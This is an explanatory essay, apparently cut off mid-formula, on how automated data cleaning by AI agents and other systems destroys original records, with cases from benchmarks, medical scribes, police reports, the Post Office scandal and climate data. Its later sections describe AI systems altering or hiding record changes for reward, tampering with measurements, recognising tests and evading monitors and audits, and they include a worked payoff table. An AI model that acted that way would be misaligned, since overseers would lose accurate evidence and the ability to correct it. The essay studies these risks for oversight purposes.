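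Seven configurations each ran three times on the altered version of each dataset and three times on the original, for 126 runs in total. One was a fixed profiling program without a language model that counted missing values, looked for duplicates, and checked types and ranges. The other six used a language model, and five of them formed a sequence, each adding something to the one before. The table shows the averages for the altered data. "Correct repairs" is the share of relevant repairs that contained the right value.

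| Configuration | Precision | Recall | F1 | Correct repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model with column names and sample rows only | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.013 | 0 |
| Profiling program, no model | 0.69 | 0.48 | 0.561 | 0 |
| Model with a statistical profile | 0.73 | 0.20 | 0.307 | 0 |
| ... and Python tools | 0.88 | 0.27 | 0.402 | 3% |
| ... and reference documents | 0.93 | 0.28 | 0.407 | 0 |
| ... and ranking of those documents | 0.80 | 0.26 | 0.376 | 0 |
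| ... and a cautious repair policy | 0.89 | 0.30 | 0.421 | 0 |

The profiling program found almost half of the errors. The best language-model configuration found 30%, though its flags were more often correct. This doesn't prove fixed programs are better in general, because Fadlallah used one small open model, gpt-oss-20b, and gave it at most ten sample rows. The planted errors may also have been more regular than natural ones, which would favour a program that looks for regular errors.

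The repairs are more worrying, because only one configuration ever proposed a correct value, and it did so about 3% of the time. The profiling program changed many values that did need repair, but none of its replacements were correct. About 6% of its repairs changed values it should have preserved or referred to a person, and about 17% matched no planted error.

The most cautious configuration made no repairs on the altered data. Fadlallah describes this as "conservative non-repair" rather than success, which is fair if the goal is a usable dataset. For an overseer, it is the best outcome in the table. When the other configurations repaired a wrong value, they almost never supplied the right one, and some repairs changed values that should have been left alone. In both cases, the original value would have been better evidence of what happened. However, the three configurations before the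 most cautious one also made no harmful or unnecessary repairs, so the absence of harm can't be attributed entirely to its policy.

Logging a decision did not guarantee that the log explained it. The last two configurations checked whether the sources they cited supported their decisions, but the wording of the sources and the decisions overlapped by only about 4% on average. This measure is crude, because a good paraphrase also scores low, but a reviewer who followed a citation would often have found little that clearly justified the decision. Fadlallah's software also had to repair malformed output from the agents in 30 runs, and it recorded that it had done so.

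### Whether the agent mentions a problem

A log helps only if the agent reports what it noticed. Chen and Arifuzzaman, in *Dual-Axis Benchmark and Preventive Scaffold*, tested this with DiscRun-Bench, a set of 33 task variants based on ten groups of data with known problems. In their example, a file lists every company in the S&P 500 share index in one comma-separated field. An agent that expects one company per column might extract only the first name in each row, and the resulting table would look normal but track only one share.

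The benchmark scores the values separately from the caveats, so an agent can get full marks for its data and none for telling the user about problems, such as a source that dropped out or data that covers only part of the period. The software detects caveats by looking for keywords in the agent's written answer.

Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 mentioned about 74% of the problems it should have when working in the ordinary way. Chen and Arifuzzaman then had it follow a fixed procedure, in which it wrote a plan listing the goals, input files and expected outputs, did the work, and verified the answer. If the verification failed, it tried again or referred the task to a person. With the procedure, Haiku's rate rose to 90%, compared with 85% for the larger Sonnet 4.6 without it. In tasks whose prompts didn't name the problem, Haiku's rate rose from 57% to 74%.

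Chen and Arifuzzaman conclude that silence is to a large extent "an elicitation problem", meaning that agents often leave out caveats because nothing in their usual procedure calls for them. In support of this, the new procedure recovered about three-fifths of the missing caveats. But part of the gain may come from how answers were scored. In 15% of Haiku's ordinary runs, the scoring software rejected an otherwise acceptable answer because it was inside an extra layer of formatting, whereas the new procedure accepted such answers. The researchers couldn't calculate from the stored outputs how much this affected the caveat rate. Two weaker models gained nothing from the new procedure.

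Without the procedure, Haiku and Sonnet almost always reported problems with units, but between them they failed to report 36 of the 37 cases in which a file's format differed from its documentation.

A caveat also gives less information than a flag. From "Some readings were missing," the pharmacist would know to be careful, but not that the missing readings were at minutes 20 and 25. And an agent can report only what it has noticed. A request for caveats may well reveal that it dropped three high readings on purpose, but if it miscopies 9.6 as 6.6 without noticing, only a comparison with the original file will reveal the change.

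### Wrong results that look normal

Yan, Deng and colleagues (2026) counted how often agents deliver wrong results without any warning in *Fail Loudly*. They ran DS-STAR, an agent that analyses data and checks its own work in several rounds, on 1,054 tasks from three benchmarks. It scored zero on 580 tasks, and in 405 of those runs, or 38% of all tasks, it delivered a normal-looking result with no sign of failure. In one type of task, an agent had to place two top-five rankings side by side. It didn't specify which rows belonged together, so it paired each row of one ranking with each row of the other and produced a tidy table of 25 rows.

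Most of these are ordinary errors in analysis, not silent alterations of a record. In another example, an agent joined two tables and lost a year that was missing from one of them. An analyst could have recovered it from the source files. But the same mistake destroys evidence if the joined table replaces its sources. Suppose an agent joins the vaccine store's temperatures to a door log by time, and the door log has no entries from minute 30 to minute 40. The join drops all three high readings, even though the agent hasn't judged any of them to be wrong.

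Yan and colleagues built a system called RADAR to catch such mistakes while an agent works. The agent has to declare the inputs and settings of each operation, and RADAR compares them with what it has recorded about the data. For example, if an agent selects rows where the country is "United States" but the column contains only "USA" and "Canada", RADAR rejects the operation and returns the actual values. It rejects the operation only if it has a complete list of the values in the column, because a value missing from a partial preview may still be in the column.

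With RADAR, silent errors fell from 405 to 289, and runs that delivered nothing fell from 84 to 24. The checks account for only part of the reduction, because RADAR also differs from DS-STAR in how it explores files. When Yan and colleagues switched off the checks and the associated repairs, RADAR made 377 silent errors, so a better estimate of their effect is the fall from 377 to 289, or 23%. When they switched off the file exploration instead, RADAR made 409.

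With RADAR, wrong transformations, such as bad joins, fell from 12.4% of delivered results to 3.7%, but errors in choosing which data to use fell only from 17.6% to 15.6%. RADAR leaves the interpretation of the task to the language model, so an agent that decided to exclude the store's high readings as "sensor faults" would probably pass its checks. But RADAR also stores each operation with its inputs and results, so the exclusion would be logged, although the pharmacist might never read the log.

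Even a reviewer who reads the changes can miss one among many. *Same Change, Different Meaning* (2026) tested language-model reviewers on edits that altered a claim, made either alone or as part of a broader rewrite. One edit changed "often" to "always" in the sentence "We often mistake familiarity for understanding". DeepSeek rejected this edit when it was the only change but approved it within the rewrite, calling it a minor shift. Across four models, the rate of wrongful approval was 23 to 60 percentage points higher when the edit was part of a rewrite.

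A checklist prevented most of these approvals, though one model, Gemma, still approved 19 of 80 altered passages. The reviewers were models reading prose, so the figures may not apply to a pharmacist reading a table. Still, it would be sensible for the agent to deliver the converted dates and any corrected temperatures as separate sets of changes.

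## Losing the original: overwriting, deletion and hidden edits

People can repair an agent's mistakes as long as somebody still has the original file. Often nobody does, usually for mundane reasons rather than because anyone wanted to hide something.

The most direct way to lose an original is to overwrite it, as when a cleaning program changes the 10.2 to 5.1 in the vaccine store's only table. A program can also lose the 10.2 without overwriting anything, by cleaning the readings in memory and saving only the result. Some systems keep old versions for a while and then delete them. Others delete source material early to save money or protect privacy. Sometimes the original survives, but the people affected can't see that the record has changed.

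### How long old versions last

Many data platforms save a new version of a table whenever a program changes it, which can preserve values that would otherwise be overwritten. Databricks' *Work with table history*, part of the documentation for one common platform, explains how to query a table as it stood at an earlier time and lists auditing among the uses. The platform stores the values in data files and keeps a separate log of each operation, with its user and time. By default, though, data files that the current version no longer needs are due for deletion after 7 days, and log entries after 30.

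Suppose a cleaning job overwrites the three high readings on 1 March. Under the default settings, an inspector would find the following:

| Date of inspection | Old readings | Log entry for the change |
|---|---|---|
| 5 March | Available | Available |
| 20 March | Blocked or deleted | Available |
| 15 April | Blocked or deleted | Probably deleted |

On 20 March the inspector could still see that a job had changed the table, but not that it had replaced a reading of 10.2. Recent versions of the software do not show anything past the 7-day limit, even if the files still exist. On older versions, the old readings stay available until somebody runs a clean-up command called VACUUM. Databricks' *Remove unused data files with vacuum* recommends running it regularly to reduce storage costs and for compliance, since old files may contain records that the organisation was supposed to delete. An optional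 feature runs the command automatically.

Databricks warns customers not to use table history as a long-term archive and explains how to extend both periods. Microsoft Fabric has a longer default but a fixed maximum: according to Microsoft's *Data retention*, a Fabric data warehouse keeps its history for 30 days unless the customer chooses another period between 1 and 120 days. Even at the longest setting, a yearly inspection would therefore have no history for most of the year unless the organisation had copied the originals elsewhere.

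Storage cost is no reason for the vaccine store to discard its original temperature readings, since a month of them takes up less than 70 kilobytes at eight bytes each. The temperatures aren't private either. Original recordings of people are harder to keep because they are larger and much more sensitive.

### Medical transcripts without the recording

AI scribes listen to medical consultations and draft the doctor's notes. They generate a record instead of cleaning an existing one, so there is no original value in a table. The closest equivalent is the audio recording, which a reviewer needs to check whether the patient said what is in the transcript.

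Transcription software can invent text. The best-known measurement of this is out of date because the software has since changed. In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested OpenAI's speech recogniser Whisper in April and May 2023 on 13,140 short recordings of people with and without aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. For 187 of the recordings, or 1.4%, Whisper produced phrases or sentences that nobody had spoken. In one recording, the speaker said only "pick the bread and peanut butter". Whisper's first transcript added softened butter in a mixing bowl, and its second added dipping sticks in egg wash.

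Across both runs, 312 transcripts contained invented text. The researchers judged 38% of these harmful because they included violent or sexual content or stereotypes (19%); made-up names, relationships or illnesses (13%); or language that implied a false source, such as a video presenter thanking viewers (8%). Some transcripts fell into more than one group.

Whisper invented text in 1.7% of recordings of speakers with aphasia and 1.2% of recordings of other speakers. Speakers with aphasia tend to pause for longer, and Whisper was more likely to invent text when a larger share of the recording was silence or background noise. It seems to have filled gaps in speech with plausible content, much as an imputation tool fills in missing values in a column, and it didn't flag what it had added.

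The researchers needed the original audio to find the invented text. They transcribed each recording twice with Whisper, looked for passages that differed, and compared those passages with transcripts made by people. They would have missed any invented text that was the same both times, so 1.4% is probably too low for these recordings.

When the researchers retested the 187 recordings in December 2023, Whisper still invented text for only 12 of them. Earlier, 312 of 374 transcripts of the same recordings had contained invented text. Speech recognisers from five other companies invented nothing comparable on these recordings. But the researchers had selected the recordings because Whisper failed on them, so the result is weak evidence of where other products might fail.

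*OpenAI's transcription tool hallucinates more than any other, experts say* (Burke and Schellmann, 2024) reported in October 2024 that Nabla was selling a medical scribe built on Whisper and erasing the audio for "data safety reasons". (Schellmann was also a researcher on the Whisper study.) Nabla estimated that the tool had transcribed 7 million visits. William Saunders, a former OpenAI engineer, objected: "You can't catch errors if you take away the ground truth."

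Nabla (2024) replied that it had trained its own version of Whisper on 7,000 hours of annotated consultations to suppress invented text. Its software also splits each note into individual facts and checks them against the transcript and other information about the patient, and clinicians review the note soon after the visit. Nabla argued that storing every recording by default would raise more ethical and privacy problems than it solved, but clinicians could store the audio of a visit if their employer allowed it and the patient consented. The company added that in 9 million visits, nobody had reported hallucination as a significant issue.

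These safeguards probably prevent many bad notes. But the automatic check compares the note with the transcript, so it could confirm a sentence the software invented while transcribing. The lack of reports is also weak evidence, because once the audio is gone, a clinician can find an invented sentence only by remembering the visit.

More recent scribes still make mistakes. *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes* compared six products in 2025 and found that none consistently produced error-free transcripts or notes. All six left out words at least once. *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, a 2026 trial, compared 18 pairs of AI and clinician notes, each pair from the same appointment. The AI's notes scored higher overall, mainly for thoroughness and organisation, but slightly lower for accuracy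 (4.67 out of 5, compared with 4.83 for the clinicians' notes). With only 18 pairs, the difference in accuracy may be due to chance.

The errors can be hard to spot in a well-written note. *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation* describes how a scribe can record a clinician's question as something the patient reported, or a symptom the patient denied as present. A reviewer with the recording could quickly settle either case. *Cross-model disagreement as a reference-free signal for prioritizing human review* proposes directing reviewers to passages where several speech recognisers disagree, but this also requires keeping the audio, at least until all of them have transcribed it.

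Retention practices vary widely. IPCSG's *Digital Exhaust or Digital Gold?* (2025), a patient group's summary of an article in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, reports that most US healthcare institutions delete the transcript once the note is final, and that many never receive the audio. Commure's *Data retention policy* sets a six-year retention period for audio, transcripts and notes. Jane's *AI Scribe*, a help page for clinic software, describes settings to keep recordings indefinitely, delete them after a set number of days, or delete them as soon as the software has generated a draft, before the clinician has read it.

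### The privacy case for deletion

There are strong reasons to delete recordings. People tell doctors things they tell nobody else, and a stolen archive of those conversations would do lasting harm. *Impact of Ambient Scribes on Primary Care Communication Pathways* points out that recordings also capture details about relatives and friends who never agreed to it. European data protection law gives health data special protection and bars organisations from keeping personal data longer than they need it.

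Hospitals also have a legal reason to delete verbatim transcripts. *The Ethics of AI Scribes as Epistemic Agents* notes that keeping a transcript can create legal exposure if it differs from the final note, but an overseer would want to find that difference. A hospital that deletes transcripts for this reason puts its own interests ahead of the patient's. Deletion also protects the patient's privacy, though, so an outsider can't easily tell which motive was decisive.

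In *Using ambient AI in clinical consultations*, Misrai, Bruchon and colleagues (2026) propose a compromise in which the clinic keeps the audio briefly under restricted access, then deletes it and keeps a transcript with the patient's identity replaced by a code. The clinic would keep the audio either until the clinician approves the transcript or for a fixed period in which auditors can check a sample. The fixed period seems better for oversight, because a hurried clinician might approve a transcript within seconds, and the audio would then be deleted before anyone had checked it.

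How much audio a clinic needs to keep depends on what the overseer wants to know. A random sample of visits can be enough to measure how often a scribe makes serious errors. If reviewers check *n* randomly chosen visits and find no serious error, they can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/*n*, or 1% for 300 visits. This requires a random sample. Nabla's opt-in recordings come from visits where both clinician and patient agreed to storage, and those visits may be easier to transcribe.

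A sample doesn't help a patient who disputes a particular note a year later, because the clinic has almost certainly deleted that recording. Commure's approach would help. If a user deletes a visit, the company keeps the data in encrypted storage for the rest of the six years, and only authorised staff can open it, for legal and audit purposes. But this creates six years of privacy risk for all patients, including the great majority who will never dispute anything.

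Another option is to let patients keep a copy, which would give them control over evidence about their own care. UCSF Health, a California hospital system, does not do this. It treats the recording as a temporary aid outside the official medical record and generally doesn't let patients make their own recordings either, partly to protect staff privacy.

### Police reports without the first draft

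Axon's Draft One works like a medical scribe, using a variant of ChatGPT to write police reports from body-camera audio. The police normally keep the recording, at least for a time, but the software's own draft may be lost. Anyone checking how well the AI works needs both the recording, to establish what happened at the scene, and the draft, because the final report mixes the AI's words with the officer's.

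In July 2025 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, reported that Draft One saved neither its first draft nor any later version. Officers edited the text, copied it into the police force's system, and lost the draft when they closed the window. The logs showed that an officer had requested a draft and signed an acknowledgement, but not which words came from the software. If a report said that a suspect had made a threatening gesture, nobody could tell whether the officer had added this or the AI had inferred it from the audio.

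EFF campaigns against AI-written police reports, but its central finding is supported by Axon's own statements. In a recorded discussion that EFF quotes, Axon's product manager said the company didn't store the original draft "by design", because it didn't want to create "more disclosure headaches" for its customers. Axon also advertised that it logged each use of the product without storing the draft.

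Axon defended this as normal police practice. It told Ars Technica, in *Cops' favorite AI tool automatically deletes evidence of when AI was used*, that police forces had long saved only the final, approved report, and that officers remained fully responsible for its content. In reply to a human rights organisation, Axon said its safeguards made the use of AI visible at every stage. The comparison with ordinary drafts is weak. When an officer revises a report in a word processor, all the words are the officer's own, so losing the early drafts doesn't obscure who wrote what.

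In October 2025, California's governor signed SB 524, which created *Penal Code section 13663*. Under this section, a police report written with AI must disclose that fact and name the program. The agency must keep the first draft for as long as it keeps the official report, along with an audit trail that identifies who used the AI and which footage the AI used. Under the law, a draft does not count as the officer's statement. This addresses a reasonable worry that, if drafts are kept, a lawyer might treat the software's mistakes as the officer's words.

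The bill's original text (California Legislature, 2025) would have required the software to keep every change and identify everyone who made one. According to a later California Legislature analysis, the Assembly narrowed the audit trail. A reviewer can still compare the first draft with the signed report and see everything that changed between them. But if an officer and a supervisor both edited the text, the reviewer can't tell from the comparison who made which change.

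EFF wrote after the signing that police could no longer use Draft One lawfully unless Axon changed it or officers saved the drafts themselves. Axon has since added a feature that keeps the original draft, planned for December 2025 according to its *Draft One User Guide* (2026). The feature is available only to US police forces. It is off by default, which Axon says gives agencies time to update their retention policies. The software still doesn't save the edited versions.

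One setting deletes a draft when the police delete the recordings behind it. This would remove the draft too early if an agency has to keep the report longer than the recordings, and the guide tells agencies in that position to leave the setting off.

A more serious gap remains even with everything switched on. Before the software writes a draft, the officer can type or dictate extra details for it to include. Axon doesn't store these notes, and the audit trail shows only that the officer supplied some. A reviewer who finds a false statement in the first draft therefore can't tell whether the AI invented it or the officer provided it, unless the recording settles the matter. If the agency allows it, an officer can also generate a draft from notes alone. There is then no recording to check, and the first draft is the earliest version anyone can recover.

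### Remote changes to Post Office accounts

The British Post Office scandal centred on Horizon, a non-AI accounting system that Fujitsu built and maintained, which recorded transactions in thousands of branches. Faults in Horizon made accounts show shortfalls that didn't exist, and the Post Office prosecuted hundreds of subpostmasters, the people who ran the branches, for offences such as theft and false accounting. Some of them suspected that somebody else could change their accounts. The Post Office denied this for years, and in 2015 it still said publicly that nobody could edit the transactions that branches had recorded.

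In December 2019, Mr Justice Fraser held in the High Court's Horizon Issues judgment in *Bates v Post Office* that Fujitsu's staff could insert, edit and delete data in branch accounts without the subpostmaster's knowledge, and that they had done so. In the original version of Horizon, which branches used until 2010, staff could also insert transactions that appeared to come from the branch itself. In a 2007 support record that came up at the trial, Fujitsu staff noted that a branch was unaware of a correction and that it was best not to tell the branch.

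An inserted transaction can do harm even when every original entry is intact. Suppose a branch should have £10,000 in cash, and does. If an engineer wrongly inserts a cash receipt of £500, the accounts show that the branch should have £10,500, so it appears to be £500 short. The subpostmaster could search the day's genuine transactions for a mistake and never find one. The Post Office generally expected subpostmasters to make up shortfalls with their own money.

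The logs were much less useful than they should have been. Until July 2015, they recorded when the Fujitsu staff with the most powerful access logged on and off, but not what they did in between. Fujitsu also kept a detailed archive of branch transactions, but subpostmasters couldn't consult it. The Post Office often relied on simpler reports because its contract limited how many archive requests it could make without paying extra.

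Even the archive data could mislead. In 2013 Helen Rose, a fraud analyst at the Post Office, looked into a payment that Horizon had automatically reversed after a connection failed. The data the Post Office normally received made it look as if the subpostmaster had reversed the payment. Rose thought the system had worked as intended, but warned that people could misinterpret the same kind of data in prosecutions. A log that attributes a change to the wrong person can be worse than no log, because a court may treat it as proof.

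In April 2021 the Court of Appeal overturned 39 convictions, and in 2024 Parliament passed a law overturning hundreds more. The first volume of the public inquiry's report, which Sir Wyn Williams published in July 2025, deals mainly with the harm to victims and their compensation, so the High Court's judgment is the better source on remote access. But the inquiry found that some Post Office employees, including senior ones, knew or should have known that Horizon could make errors, while the organisation maintained that its data was always accurate.

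### The missing climate records

The Climatic Research Unit (CRU) at the University of East Anglia lost some of its original data through data cleaning done without AI. Since the early 1980s, its researchers have combined temperature records from weather stations around the world. These records need correction when stations move, instruments change, or observers start taking readings at a different time of day. CRU adjusted the affected series, but for some sites it kept only the adjusted values. It later explained that in the 1980s it had lacked the storage space to keep the multiple sources for those sites.

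The loss attracted little attention until November 2009, when somebody published more than a thousand emails stolen from CRU. Critics accused its scientists of manipulating data, and the missing originals looked suspicious. CRU couldn't refute the charge from its own archive alone, but it had documented its adjustments in technical reports published in the mid-1980s, and the national weather services that had supplied the original readings generally still had them.

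The most detailed of the inquiries that followed was the Independent Climate Change E-mails Review (2010), led by the former civil servant Sir Muir Russell. To test whether CRU could have hidden anything, the review team downloaded station data from public sources and wrote its own program to calculate the global trend. This took less than two days, and the result closely matched CRU's. The review concluded that the scientists' rigour and honesty were not in doubt, but criticised their lack of openness. In particular, it said CRU should have published a clear list of the stations behind each version of its dataset. Without one, an outsider could confirm the overall trend but would struggle to reproduce CRU's exact figures.

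Berkeley Earth, a project led by the physicist Richard Muller, who had doubted the quality of the existing temperature records, ran a larger check. His team gathered data from more than 36,000 stations and used a different statistical method, which splits a record wherever a station seems to have changed instead of adjusting it beforehand. The team found that the land had warmed by about 0.9 °C between the 1950s and the 2000s, broadly in line with earlier estimates. Some of the same stations appear in all of these datasets, so the reconstructions aren't fully independent. They are strong evidence that CRU's adjustments hadn't created the warming, but they can't recover a particular station's lost readings.

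The Global Historical Climatology Network, which the US agency NOAA maintains, avoids much of this trouble by publishing both an unadjusted and an adjusted version of its monthly data. Anyone can subtract one from the other to see what the corrections did at each station. The unadjusted version lacks NOAA's corrections, but a national weather service may have processed the values first. Critics can also calculate the global trend from both versions. The corrections make the land appear to have warmed somewhat more, but corrections to ocean temperatures have the opposite effect, and together they slightly reduce the long-term warming.

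Publishing both versions also lets researchers test whether the corrections make the data more accurate. In 2016 Zeke Hausfather and colleagues compared ordinary US weather stations with nearby stations in a newer reference network, which NOAA had designed to need no such corrections. The corrected data from the ordinary stations matched the reference stations better than the raw data did. If NOAA had kept only the corrected data, the researchers could still have measured how much it differed from the reference data, but they couldn't have told whether the corrections had made that difference smaller or larger.

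## When the system being checked also cleans the record

Hausfather and his colleagues could test NOAA's corrections because the reference stations had played no part in making them. A system that cleans its own record has no such outside check. Suppose the vaccine store's controller contains a model that forecasts the temperature, and an engineer reuses the forecasts to clean the sensor data. This is a natural choice, since the forecasts already exist and are usually accurate, but it creates a loop:

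1. The model predicts 5.1 °C for minute 35, and the sensor reads 10.2.
2. The cleaning software treats the disagreement as a sensor error.
3. It replaces the reading with the prediction, or moves it part of the way there.
4. Engineers score the model against the cleaned record, or retrain it on that record.

An ordinary outlier rule could also have rejected the 10.2, but it compares readings with each other. The software in this loop compares them with the model's output, so it removes evidence of the model's mistakes. If the model wrongly predicts 7.5 and the sensor correctly reads 5.0, the software may replace the sensor's reading even though it is normal.

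### The effect on the error score

Let *x* be a reading, *p* the model's prediction and *a* a number between 0 and 1 that sets how far the software moves the reading. The cleaned value is

*c* = (1 − *a*)*x* + *ap*.

Subtracting *p* from both sides gives the error that an engineer would measure from the cleaned record:

*c* − *p* = (1 − *a*)(*x* − *p*).

The software multiplies every error by 1 − *a*, so it multiplies the mean squared error by (1 − *a*)². If it moves each reading halfway to the prediction, the mean squared error falls to a quarter of its original value, even though the model hasn't changed. An auditor who knows *a* can recover the original value by dividing the reported one by (1 − *a*)², as long as *a* is below 1 and the software used the same *a* for every reading.

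Most cleaning is selective, though. In another invented case, a model makes 1,000 predictions, of which 950 are wrong by 1 °C and 50 by 10 °C. Its mean squared error is (950 × 1² + 50 × 10²) / 1,000 = 5.95. The table shows how different kinds of cleaning affect that figure.

| Treatment of the readings | Reported mean squared error | Largest reported error (°C) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.95 | 10 |
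| Replace the 50 that disagree most with the model's predictions | 0.95 | 1 |
| Leave those 50 out | 1.00 | 1 |
| Move all 1,000 readings 60% of the way to the prediction | 0.95 | 4 |

Replacing 50 readings and blending all 1,000 give the same score to two decimal places, but they leave different evidence. After blending, the 50 bad predictions still stand out because their errors are ten times as large as the rest. After replacement, they look like the model's best predictions, with errors of zero. Those 50 cases made up 84% of the total squared error, and an auditor would need them to learn when the model fails.

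The engineer might reply that the sensor really did fail 50 times. If so, those readings contain no information about the model, and the engineer should leave them out, which gives an error of 1.00. Replacement gives 0.95 because it counts 50 untested predictions as perfect. The gap is small here, but if the sensor had failed half the time, replacement would have halved the reported error.

### Drift alarms and retraining

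Models often get worse as conditions change, for example when a compressor wears out. Engineers call this drift. Many systems raise an alarm when the model's recent errors exceed a limit. Suppose the number of 10 °C errors rises from 50 to 200 in 1,000. Measured against the original readings, the mean squared error rises from 5.95 to 20.8. If the software replaces every reading that produced such an error, the reported figure instead falls from 0.95 to 0.80, so the model appears to have improved.

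Blending does less damage. Moving every reading 60% of the way would give a reported figure of about 3.3, so an alarm set at 2 would still go off, though only once the true figure had passed 12.5. An alarm that counted replacements would also have worked, since they rose from 50 to 200. A similar rise in flags alerted NASA's ozone team that something was happening.

The feedback is stronger if the model forecasts from cleaned values. A very simple model might predict no change from the last cleaned value, while the software rejects any reading more than 2 °C from the prediction and records the prediction instead. In the store's hour of readings, the last one before the gap was 5.0 °C, so the software would fill the gap with 5.0 and then reject 9.6, 10.2 and 9.4, recording 5.0 each time. The record would match the sensor again once the store cooled to 5.2. If the compressor had failed for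 good, the software would have kept recording 5.0 °C for as long as the store stayed warm.

Retraining can correct a model that has drifted, but only if the training data differs from the model's predictions. Suppose the store's usual temperature rises from 5 to 6 °C while the model still predicts 5. With 60% blending, the record shows 5.4, and a model retrained on it predicts 5.4. The next round gives 5.64. Each round removes 40% of the remaining error, whereas one round on the original readings could have removed all of it. Now suppose the temperature rises to 9 °C and the software replaces every reading more than 2 °C from the prediction with the prediction itself. The record then shows 5.0 throughout, so retraining changes nothing.

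Experiments on models trained on other models' output support the same conclusion, though they didn't involve cleaning software. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues trained a series of language models, each on text from the one before. The models lost rare content first and eventually produced nonsense. When the researchers kept 10% of the original text in each round, the decline was minor. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues found that errors kept growing when they replaced the old data in each round, but stayed bounded when they kept the old data and added the new.

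Training on model output can also work well if something other than the model checks it, as when developers keep only the generated programs that pass tests. The self-cleaning loop has no such independent check, because the software uses the model's predictions to judge the only outside evidence. But real readings still enter the record when they roughly agree with the model, so a general collapse seems less likely than a permanent failure to recognize large, unusual events.

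### Accident, training pressure and concealment

The engineer who reused the forecasts created the loop by accident. Nothing in the system benefits from the better score, and once someone notices the loop, giving the cleaning software a different reference should fix it.

The problem is harder to fix if the system's training reward depends on the recorded data. Suppose the controller gets a reward for each hour that the recorded temperature stays at or below 8.0 °C, and that it can adjust both the cooling and the strictness of the cleaning. Training makes actions that bring more reward more common, so if stricter cleaning is an easier way to get the reward than cooling, training will tend to make the controller clean more strictly, even if it has nothing like a plan to mislead anyone.

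Selection can produce hiding without any intention to hide. Hochberg (2026), in *Fixed or just hidden?*, recalls an experiment with digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves. The experimenter eliminated those that replicated faster than their parents. The organisms evolved to recognise the test and stop replicating during it.

Hochberg models mathematically when penalties have this effect on AI systems in training. In his model, a system can work honestly, cheat openly, cheat in a way that is harder to detect, or report that a task is impossible. The following numbers are invented to fit the vaccine store. The system gets a reward of 1 for an hour that looks safe. Cooling subtracts 0.30 from its score, altering the record subtracts 0.05, and hiding the alteration subtracts another 0.05. A monitor catches 90% of open alterations and 30% of hidden ones, and the system loses the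 reward if caught.

| Action | Pay without a penalty | Pay with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Cool the store when the compressor works | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Give up when the compressor is broken | 0 | 0 |
| Alter the record openly | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Alter the record and hide it | 0.90 | 0.60 |

Without the penalty, open alteration always earns the highest reward. The penalty helps when the compressor works, because honest cooling then earns the most. When the compressor is broken, hidden alteration earns the most, and the monitor flags 30% of those hours instead of 90%, although every record is still false. To make giving up the better choice, the monitor would have to catch more than 90% of hidden alterations.

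The controller may also be unsure whether the compressor works. With these numbers, once the chance of a broken compressor exceeds about 14%, the controller does better by hiding an alteration than by trying to cool the store. It would then also hide alterations in some hours when cooling would have succeeded.

Hochberg finds two remedies under which hiding isn't always the controller's best option. One is to stop rewarding altered records, for instance by scoring the controller on a probe whose data it can't change. The other is to reward accurate reports that a task is impossible. If the controller were certain that the compressor was broken, the reward for a report would have to be more than 0.60. Engineers would also need to check some reports so that false ones didn't become an easy source of reward.

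This result is theoretical, and real training may not reach the behaviour that earns the most reward. In Hochberg's simulations of a common training method, hidden cheating that was very rare at first didn't always spread. Still, Hochberg notes that OpenAI cites the risk of hidden cheating as its reason for leaving rewards unchanged when its misalignment monitors flag a training sample.

Deliberate concealment is a narrower case, in which the system chooses a change because it predicts that the change will stop a reviewer from finding something. Researchers have seen current models try to hide misbehaviour, but David Rein of the evaluation group METR writes that the models still seem relatively bad at it (Rein, 2026, *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*).

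All three causes can leave the same 5.1 in the archive, so an investigator has to look at when the cleaning is stricter. If the cleaning became stricter while the system was being trained for reward, the reward is a likely cause. If it is stricter when the system has signs that an audit is coming, concealment becomes more plausible. An accidental loop should show neither pattern.

Engineers can also test a system before they rely on it. In *Give your agent a job it cannot finish*, Neely (2026) describes a simple test in which someone removes one receipt from a folder of expenses and asks an agent to match every expense to a receipt. The agent passes if it identifies the missing receipt and changes nothing, and fails if it invents a receipt or edits a total. For the vaccine store, an engineer could delete a reading and see whether the agent reports the gap. Neely warns that one pass proves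 little, partly because newer models increasingly recognise tests and may behave differently in them.

### Measurement tampering and what a model knows

A controller can also make the original value misleading. If it blows cold air at the probe while the rest of the store warms up, the probe reads 5.1 and the archive correctly records 5.1. A complete log would show no changes, because nobody changed the data.

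*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023) defines measurement tampering as an AI system manipulating several measurements so that results look good although it hasn't achieved the intended outcome. A coding system also does this when it recognises the tests for its program and returns the expected answers. The word "several" matters because the obvious defence against tampering with one sensor is to add more. A second probe would expose the cold-air trick unless the controller could cool both.

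The benchmark has four datasets of text examples with measurements attached. A detector receives cases in which every measurement indicates success and has to work out which successes are real. The hope is that a model able to predict the measurements will process real and false successes differently. For example, it should do different internal calculations when it forecasts 5.1 because the store is cold than when it forecasts 5.1 because cold air is hitting the probe. The paper's detection methods beat simple alternatives on most of the datasets but still made many mistakes.

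This is part of the wider problem of how to train a model to report what it represents internally. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates the problem with a diamond in a guarded vault. A model predicts what the vault's camera will show after a series of actions. In some cases the diamond is gone, but somebody has tampered with the camera so that it still shows the diamond. To predict the picture accurately, the model may have to represent the theft internally, while the people watching see only the diamond.

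Training can't easily separate an honest reporter from one that gives whatever answer a human would find convincing. When asked "Was the vaccine store too warm?", the honest reporter answers from the model's internal estimate of the air temperature, while the other predicts what a pharmacist would conclude from the record and gives that answer. Their answers differ only when the record is wrong, so both get full marks if engineers train only on cases they can check. Christiano and colleagues went through a series of training strategies and described a way each could fail.

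An overseer therefore can't replace a lost reading by asking the model what happened. The answer may well be true, but the overseer would need other evidence to know that.

### How audits can increase concealment

In *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?*, the economists Gans and Holden (2026) examine more frequent inspections as a possible response. In their model, an agent chooses between an authorised and an unauthorised action. If it chooses the unauthorised one, it also chooses how much effort to put into hiding it. The provider, the company responsible for the agent, commits in advance to random audits and writes the agent's objective, including the size of any penalty. The agent knows the odds and takes whichever option scores best under that objective.

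In a simplified version, an unauthorised action is worth

*g* − *h* − *rqS*,

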